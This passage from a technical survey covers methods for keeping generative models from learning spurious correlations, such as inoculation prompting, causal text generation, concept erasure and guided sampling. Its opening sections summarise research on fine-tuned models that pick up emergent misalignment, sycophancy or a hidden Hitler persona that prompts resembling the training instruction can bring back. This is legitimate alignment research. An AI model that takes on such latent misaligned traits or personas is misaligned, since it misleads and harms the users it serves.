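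The meaning of the instruction matters. When the team inoculated models against emergent misalignment from insecure code, an instruction that described the faulty code worked, but a similarly worded one that only mentioned writing code for users did not.

In another test, the team first trained a small model to write in Spanish when called "Bob" and in capitals when called "Alice". They then fine-tuned it on capitalized Spanish, with "You are Bob." in front of each example. The name suppressed Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did, while "You are Alice." had a weaker effect on capitals. A name's correlated attributes can therefore help with inoculation, at least sometimes.

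Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, tested the method on a correlation between subject and rating. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict the scores of restaurant reviews. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores and all others had low ones. The test reversed this pattern. The best instruction told the model during training to rely on ambiance, and it recovered most of the accuracy that the correlation had cost. Instructions that named food or shoe size did much worse. (This is a prediction task, so it doesn't show how the method affects generated text.)

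In another test, they fine-tuned a model on replies from r/changemyview that were both persuasive and toxic. Asking for a mean reply during training made the model's later replies less toxic and slightly more persuasive.

The right wording can be hard to find. Telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced sycophancy, while "respond as if" was much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that, before training, most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour. In four of their five comparisons, this strength correlated with how well the instruction worked, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the model didn't follow the instructions. A developer also has to know about the unwanted attribute beforehand. Early results suggested that the effect can weaken with longer training.

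### Limits of inoculation

Part of the effect may come from changing the prompt rather than from naming the trait. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* repeats seven of the earlier set-ups and adds irrelevant instructions, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." These instructions also suppressed traits in some of the set-ups. A model can learn to show everything it was taught only when a particular sentence is in the prompt. Inoculation often weakened the wanted trait for the same reason, so training on A's papers with a fixed instruction could lose A's manner along with the academic register.

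Varying the wording of the instruction usually restored the wanted trait. When French was the wanted trait and playfulness the unwanted one, thousands of rewordings brought back most of the French and only a little playfulness. But in most other setups, the unwanted trait came back too. Each result comes from a single training run on a fairly weak model, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

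The unwanted trait can also return when a prompt resembles the inoculation instruction. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 specially formatted answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. Asked its name in that format, the model answered Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculating it with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in nine of ten runs. But with the same sentence in the test prompt, the rate was close to 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. A different inoculation instruction worked better, and only very similar prompts brought the persona back.

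A user's request for a text by A that "must not sound academic" may resemble the training instruction closely enough to bring the academic register back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that more of the suppressed behaviour returns when a prompt's internal activations are closer to those for the inoculation instruction. Similarity in activations predicts the effect better than similarity in wording, so developers could use it to choose which prompts to test.

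The problem is sometimes smaller when the model writes its own training examples. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against giving false answers to trivia questions. When the test prompt included the exact instruction used in training, 11.6% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Prompts that only resembled the instruction no longer caused misalignment in the model trained on its own answers. The same change did not help Qwen3-32B.

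Suppressing a trait doesn't teach a model what to do instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* points out that when a user states something false, a model that stops agreeing still has to reject the claim and give the right answer. Inoculation rarely got models to do this. Similarly, stopping a model from writing academically as A doesn't teach it how A writes informally.

### Labels and added examples together

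A few real examples of the rare combination can fill that gap. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, studied training sets in which 95% of the examples showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait, and the 5% that were clean showed only the wanted one. Ordinary inoculation puts the instruction before every example. Stratified inoculation prompting, their method, puts it only before the mixed examples. It also repeats the clean examples until they make up 25% of training and gives them various other prompts, some of which include instructions not to show the unwanted trait.

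They tested six pairs of traits, such as confidence and a poetic style, or technical vocabulary and harmful financial advice, on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On average, the unwanted trait appeared less often with the new method than with ordinary inoculation, and the model kept more of the wanted one. Some of the benefit came from repeating the clean examples, but the new method still did better when ordinary inoculation repeated them equally often. Training on the clean examples alone taught less of the wanted trait, and extending that training made many answers worse.

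Repetition helped much more here than in Chai and colleagues' experiments, possibly because Dymkiewicz and colleagues fine-tuned with adapters, which change only a small number of weights. Chai and colleagues had suggested that reweighting would work better with such methods because the model would be less likely to memorize the duplicates. Neither team directly compared training with and without adapters.

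Mistaking mixed examples for clean ones made the unwanted trait much more common, but putting the instruction in front of clean examples by mistake did little harm. For author A, a developer should therefore keep the academic instruction on any text whose register is unclear, and repeat only the clearly informal texts.

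## Changing the model or the sampling

Developers who cannot change the training data can still change what a model learns from it, alter the model's internal activations, or correct its output during sampling.

### A text generator with a hidden confounder

Hu and Li built a text generator that aims for p(x|do(a)). It combines the text x and its label a with an unobserved confounder z and a proxy c for that confounder, such as the type of business in a review. Only a small part of the training texts have a proxy label. The model gives the four variables the joint probability

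p(x, a, z, c) = p(x|a, z) · p(a|z) · p(c|z) · p(z)

Here z is a list of numbers. An encoder network estimates z from a text, its label and its proxy label, or a dummy value if the proxy label is missing. A decoder network is trained to reproduce the text from z and the label. Both are versions of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. They train together as a variational autoencoder, whose training also penalizes estimates of z that stray far from a standard bell curve.

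To generate a text, the system carries out the backdoor adjustment by sampling: it draws z from its distribution across the whole training set and gives it to the decoder with the requested label. (A small adversarial network imitates that distribution, which has no simple formula.)

With this training alone, the decoder can learn to ignore the label. The encoder reads the complete text, so z can include the sentiment of a review or A's turns of phrase, and the decoder then has no need for the label. Hu and Li prevent this with counterfactual texts. For each training text, the encoder estimates z, the system switches the label, and the decoder writes a new text from the same z. Three additional losses apply to the new text:

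1. A classifier must recognize the switched label in it, which makes the decoder use the label.
2. The encoder must recover the same z from it as from the original, so that switching the label changes nothing else.
3. If the original has a proxy label, the z recovered from the new text must still predict it. A restaurant review that turns negative must remain a restaurant review.

For the two authors, the losses would require the model to turn a paper by A into a paper by B, not an informal text by B.

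### Reviews and biographies

Hu and Li tested the model on two datasets with strong correlations. In the first, the model had to control the sentiment of Yelp reviews, where 90% of restaurant reviews were positive and 90% of other reviews were negative. Of the 510,000 training reviews, 10,000 were labeled with the type of business, and about 1,000 of those went against the correlation. The second dataset contained 43,000 short biographies. Occupations were divided into two groups, one associated with each gender, and gender matched the occupation group in 95% of the biographies. Only 3,000 biographies had an occupation label, and 150 of those went against the correlation.

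They compared their model with three baselines. The first was conditioned only on the target label. The second was also conditioned on the confounder (business type or occupation), with a classifier predicting any missing labels. The third used GeDi, in which a second language model conditioned on the confounder adjusted the first baseline's output. They also tested their own model without the second and third losses.

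The measure of leakage is again the match rate M, where 50% means no correlation. If the classifier for the type of business, which was 85% accurate, makes both kinds of error equally often, it turns a true M into

measured M = 0.15 + 0.7 · M

A model that reproduced the 90% rate in the reviews would therefore score 78%. The classifier for biographies was 90% accurate, so the formula there is 0.1 + 0.8 · M. The last column of the table shows the values of M obtained by reversing these formulas.

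| Model | Correct target attribute | Perplexity | Measured match | Estimated true match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Yelp reviews** | | | | |
| Plain | 79.1% | 50.4 | 78.7% | 91% |
| Two labels | 80.3% | 50.8 | 78.9% | 91% |
| GeDi | 80.9% | 83.2 | 74.3% | 85% |
| Hu and Li, first loss only | 91.1% | 54.1 | 89.2% | (above 100%) |
| Hu and Li, all losses | 96.3% | 51.3 | 59.8% | 64% |
| **Biographies** | | | | |
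| Plain | 95.5% | 17.0 | 84.7% | 93% |
| Two labels | 93.3% | 18.5 | 72.3% | 78% |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 27.8 | 75.2% | 82% |
| Hu and Li, first loss only | 97.3% | 29.4 | 70.1% | 75% |
| Hu and Li, all losses | 99.2% | 32.0 | 62.4% | 66% |

The plain models reproduced the correlations in their training data almost exactly. With all three losses, the estimated leakage L = 2M − 1 fell from 0.82 to 0.28 on the reviews and from 0.87 to 0.31 on the biographies, so roughly a third remained in both cases.

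A figure above 100% is impossible, so the correction is only approximate. The classifier was probably more accurate on generated texts than on real ones. If so, the full model's true match on reviews is between 60% and 64%. Human raters put the full model's match at 56% for reviews and 60% for biographies, and the two-label model's at 73% and 82%.

Used alone, the first loss made leakage on the reviews worse. Its classifier had learned sentiment from the correlated reviews, so it probably associated text about restaurants with positive reviews and rewarded the decoder for producing it. A classifier that had learned to recognize A mostly from papers would reward citations in the same way.

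The two-label model did no better than the plain one on the reviews. The labelling classifier's errors explain some of this. If 85% of the labels were right and the business type were chosen at random for each generated text, the match would still be about 80%. An estimated 91% of the labels were right, so the model also seems to have made little use of the second label.

Reducing the leakage made the biographies less fluent. Their perplexity rose from 17.0 to 32.0, compared with 18.0 for real biographies. Human raters scored them only slightly lower, at 4.25 out of 5 compared with 4.43 for the two-label model. The perplexity of the reviews hardly changed. No output was longer than 20 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works for longer text.

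The same model can also rewrite existing text. It reversed the sentiment of reviews 77% of the time, compared with 44% and 35% for two older methods, which often returned the review unchanged. But its rewrites kept much less of the original wording than theirs did, which could be a problem for anyone who wants to make A's papers informal while keeping A's phrasing.

Hedging is both an academic convention and one of A's habits, so the model could encode it in z or in what the decoder associates with A's name. If z encodes the hedging, text generated under A's name with an informal z will lose it. If the decoder associates it with A's name, it will appear in every register. The three losses don't guarantee that the model will make the choice a reader who knows A would make.

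### When the confounder is unknown

Hu and Li's method depends on a proxy that carries enough information about the confounder. Chen and colleagues write that without such an assumption, different causal models can fit the data equally well but predict different effects of setting the label, so more training on the same data can't identify the correct one.

Even if nobody knows why A's texts are academic, the data limit the share of academic text under p(x|do(a)) to between 45% and 95%. These limits are known as Manski bounds. A's academic texts make up 45% of the two-author corpus, and setting the author to A would not change them. B wrote the other half, and if A had written those texts instead, anywhere from none to all of them might have been academic. The range includes both the 90% that would be right if A chose the register and the 50% that would be right if an editor chose it.

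The width of the range equals the share of the corpus that other people wrote. If an author wrote 1% of a corpus and 90% of that author's writing is academic, the bounds are 0.9% and 99.9%. Most authors in a large language model's training data wrote far less than 1% of it, so the data alone rule out almost nothing for them.

CAUVADE, a method by Chen and colleagues, produces several image generators that fit the same data but produce different interventional images. It sorts images into clusters representing values of the hidden confounder. A training weight sets how strongly the model is rewarded for being less certain about which cluster an image belongs to, and each setting of the weight leads to a different generator. Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a small increase in the weight changes the interventional images much more than it worsens the fit to the data.

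The tests used two kinds of images with known answers: digits on green or blue backgrounds, and photographs of faces. The table compares those answers with the estimates at four settings of the weight.

| Label set to | Feature measured | True share | Manski bounds | CAUVADE estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | Blue background | 40% | 28–82% | 49–72% |
| Digit 1 | Blue background | 60% | 42–88% | 54–83% |
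| Not young | Heavy makeup | 33% | 26–73% | 40–57% |
| Young | Heavy makeup | 46% | 14–67% | 39–51% |

All the estimates lie within the bounds, but in two of the four cases the true share falls outside their range. Chen and colleagues do not claim to cover every possible answer. When they restarted an earlier causal method from different random states, it gave nearly the same estimate each time. For the digit 0 that estimate was 58%, while the true value was 40%, so agreement between training runs is poor evidence that a causal answer is right.

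The bounds apply to both text and images, although the generator handles only images. Learning how the corpus was produced can narrow the bounds. For example, a record of which pieces an editor assigned would help more than adding a million texts from the same source.

### Correcting a generator after training

If the data do record the confounder, developers may not need to train a new model. Sakurai and Yamanishi start from a finished diffusion model, which has learned to predict the noise in a corrupted example. They continue its training with a new target for each example:

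new target = old prediction + w · (true noise − old prediction)

The weight w is p(label)/p(label|attribute), a propensity weight scaled by how common the label is. It would be 5 for A's informal texts and 0.56 for A's academic ones. A wrong weight does no harm if the old model already predicts the noise correctly, because the difference in brackets then averages to zero. When the old model is wrong, a good weight moves it in the right direction. Sakurai and Yamanishi claim a weaker version of double robustness, the property that an estimate stays correct as long as either of its two parts is correct.

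Their proof of improvement holds only for weights below 2, so they cap them at 1.9. With that cap, A's informal texts would supply 28% of A's total weight instead of half. Large weights are also a problem because, by their formula, a model that fitted the new targets exactly would have 1 − w times its old error. At a weight of 1.9, the error would be 90% as large as before, in the opposite direction.

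The method did better in tests than this suggests. On artificial data shaped like a spiral, Sakurai and Yamanishi measured how far the generated examples were from the true ones for very rare combinations. The method reduced the median distance from 4.79 to 3.66. A weighted model trained from scratch reached 3.77 with at least two and a half times as many passes through the data, and ordinary guidance reached 4.08. On simpler data, the method changed little, while guidance doubled the distance by pulling examples towards the common combinations. The weights contributed to the gain on the spiral, which was much smaller when Sakurai and Yamanishi replaced them with random numbers.

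The researchers' only test with text used embeddings, lists of 768 numbers that each represent an online comment. They generated extra embeddings to retrain a toxicity classifier, but didn't turn them into sentences. In a single run, the gap in false-alarm rates between comments that mention Black people and other comments fell from 8.2 to 4.6 percentage points.

A language model predicts tokens instead of noise, so the closest equivalent is to fine-tune a finished model with capped propensity weights. This handles shared features well, but the weights apply to complete texts, so if A hedges in emails, those hedges will become more frequent in training.

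### Separate representations for separate attributes

A model could also keep author and register in separate parts of its internal representation. Many methods train for this by penalizing statistical dependence between the parts. But in the two-author corpus, a text's author predicts its register 90% of the time, so two accurate parts must depend on each other. A penalty strict enough to remove that dependence makes at least one of them less accurate.

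A better rule is to require independence only among texts with the same value of an attribute. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, show that this can fail too. In their example, "walking" includes both strolls and brisk walks, and some people hardly ever walk briskly. Similarly, among academic texts, writer A might produce mostly reviews and writer B mostly lab reports. Requiring independence within "academic" would then destroy information about the kind of text. Hu and Chen's method clusters the data to find such subtypes and requires independence only within each cluster.

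In one test, models classified digits as odd or even. Colour was correlated with the correct answer in training, and that correlation was reversed in the test. A model with no separation was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.9% for a method that penalized all dependence and 58.5% for one that penalized it only within attribute values. Hu and Chen's method was right 85.2% of the time. Separating attributes with the wrong rule was therefore much worse than not separating them. These models only predict attributes, so it is unclear whether a generator would gain as much.

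### Removing a direction from the activations

Another approach removes the unwanted attribute from a model's activations. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for making the smallest change that leaves an attribute z uncorrelated with the activations x. If z is known for each text, and is a single number, the formula is

x′ = x − Cov(x, z) / Var(z) · (z − average z)

It subtracts from each activation the value that a linear regression on z predicts. Afterwards, no linear model can predict z from the activations better than one that ignores them.

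Suppose a model represents each text in the two-author corpus with two numbers. The author number is 1 for A's manner and −1 for B's, and the register number is 1 for academic and −1 for informal. Each has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. To erase the register, the formula subtracts 0.8 times the register number from the author number, then sets the register number to zero.

| Text | Author number before | Register number before | Author number after |
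|---|---|---|---|
| A, academic (450 texts) | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| A, informal (50) | 1 | −1 | 1.8 |
| B, academic (50) | −1 | 1 | −1.8 |
| B, informal (450) | −1 | −1 | −0.2 |

The average is now zero for both registers, as intended, but the 900 most typical texts have lost 80% of their author signal. Information about the register also remains, because anyone who knows that a text is by A can tell from its value (0.2 or 1.8) whether it is academic.

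*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is general. If attributes A and B are correlated, no method can remove A both overall and within each value of B while keeping any linear signal of B. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) extends LEACE to also preserve the covariance with the attribute to be kept. In the two-number example, this only multiplies the last column by about 2.8, so the register remains just as readable when the author is known.

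He and colleagues instead remove any difference in the author number between the same author's registers. A's academic and informal texts then differ only in the register number, so the author number stays at 1 or −1. The author number still predicts the register 90% of the time, but only because author and register are correlated.

They tested this on image embeddings, with 85 pairs of facial attributes and four image models. After ordinary LEACE, the erased attribute was still detectable within groups in all four models. They also tried to hide from chest X-ray embeddings whether a patient had a chest tube, while keeping the diagnosis. The tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. A test on all patients together did not show this, since the erased embeddings revealed less about the tube than the diagnosis alone did. The new version recovered most of the diagnostic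 accuracy that LEACE had lost, with about as much leakage within groups. Someone who removes register from a language model should therefore check for it among texts by the same author as well as in the whole corpus.

The correction within authors, like backdoor adjustment, needs texts in both registers. It also assumes that manner and register have different directions. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, removing the register direction leaves 80% of the length of the manner direction. If A's manner consists entirely of hedges and definitions, the two directions could be the same, and removing one would leave nothing of the other. These methods remove only linear signals, so a nonlinear predictor, such as the later layers of a language model, may still recover the register.

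The same trade-off applies to steering, which changes a model's activations during generation. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a concept's direction is the special case of LEACE in which activations have a mean of zero, equal variances and no correlations.

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes a direction only during fine-tuning, so the model must learn its new task without it. A developer could block the academic direction while training on A's papers and restore it afterwards. EDITORS, which suppresses content-related activity while a model learns its authors, shows that a similar idea can work for subject matter. Register may be harder because, while inoculation prompting makes academic text less surprising during training, blocking the direction could make it more surprising. The model might then learn another way to produce academic text when given A's name.

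### Discarding and reweighting drafts

The simplest correction leaves the model alone and selects among its drafts. Hu and Li suggest, as future work, converting an existing model's p(x|a) into p(x|do(a)) with the formula

p(x|do(a)) = Σ_z p(x|a) · p(z|x, a) · p(a) / p(a|z)

In the two-author corpus, the last factor is 5 for an informal draft by A and 0.56 for an academic one. The system can match this ratio by keeping every informal draft and one in nine academic drafts. Out of 100 drafts under A's name, it would keep about 10 of each kind, so it generates an average of five drafts for each one it keeps. If a user wants only informal text, the average is ten.

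This works only if the model sometimes writes informally as A, and if the classifier that sorts the drafts doesn't label them academic just because A hedges.

### Guidance away from the register

Guidance normally strengthens a label, but it can also weaken an attribute. To move A's texts away from the academic register, a sampler can multiply each text's probability by a power of the odds that it is informal:

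p(x|A) · (p(informal|x) / p(academic|x))^v

Suppose a classifier gives odds of nine to one in favour of the right register. With v = 0.5, the academic share under A's name falls from 90% to 50%, and with v = 1 it falls to 10%. A more confident classifier would need a smaller v for the same effect, so a developer has to find the right v by counting academic texts in the output.

Reducing the academic register also reduces habits that A shares with it, so the output becomes less academic partly by becoming less like A. Suppose that 80% of A's informal texts contain hedges, and that the classifier gives these texts even odds of being informal and the other 20% odds of nine to one. The hedged share of informal texts then falls to 57% with v = 0.5 and 31% with v = 1.

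The GeDi results show that steering with the confounder can also make text worse. On the reviews, the estimated match fell only from 91% to 85%, while perplexity rose from 50.4 to 83.2. On the biographies, the match fell further, but more of the texts had the wrong gender.

*Causal Time Series Generation via Diffusion Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds the backdoor adjustment into guidance instead. In its example, summer holidays bring both heat and less traffic near a school, so an ordinary generator may learn that heat reduces traffic. The method learns a set of possible environments, such as holidays and term time. At each step, it averages the model's predictions across those environments, then applies guidance to the average.

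A language model with labels for both author and register could do something similar for each token:

p(next token | text so far, do(A)) = Σ_z p(next token | text so far, A, z) · weight(z)

The weights have to start at each register's share of the whole corpus, here 0.5, and then change as the text gives more evidence of its register. Suppose again that 80% of academic texts and 20% of informal ones open with a hedge. After such an opening, the academic register has a weight of 0.8. If the weights had started at A's own shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the academic weight would be 0.97, and the procedure would be the same as ordinary conditioning on A's name. Averaging is useful only when the request doesn't specify a register, because a model like this can otherwise be given the register label directly.

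### Guidance towards a style

Sampling can also target a particular author's style directly. In *Learning to Generate Text in Arbitrary Writing Styles*, Khan, Wang and colleagues (2023) represent an author's style as a vector, produced by an authorship model trained on comments by one million Reddit users. Their method, StyleMC, needs only a few hundred words of the author's writing.

In the first stage, a small network predicts the finished text's style vector from the text so far, and the sampler raises the scores of tokens that should bring this vector closer to the author's. The second stage revises complete texts, because a style vector is reliable only for a whole document. It repeatedly masks two tokens, has another language model fill the gap, and accepts or rejects the change at random, favouring changes that improve style and fluency. When restyling an existing text, it also favours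 changes that preserve meaning. Leaving all nouns untouched improved the results, in line with the earlier finding that authorship representations hardly depend on nouns.

Khan and colleagues report better results than GPT-4 prompted with sample texts, although GPT-4 has long been out of date. They also mixed two authors' style vectors in different proportions, and the rates of capital letters and punctuation changed accordingly.

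They expected a method guided by a style model to score well on that model, so they evaluated it with two others. One had the same design but was trained on data from five million users. The other was Wegmann and colleagues' model, which depends less on topic. Neither model distinguishes an author's personal style from register. The 800 target authors wrote in four subreddits, including one where people answer history questions at length, so a high score could partly reflect the tone of a forum.

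If the only sample of A's writing is a paper, the style vector will include the academic register, and guiding the model more strongly towards that vector will make a wedding speech more academic. A developer could try subtracting the average vector of academic texts by many authors and adding the average vector of informal ones, but this would give the wrong style for an author whose own shift from academic to informal writing differs from the average.
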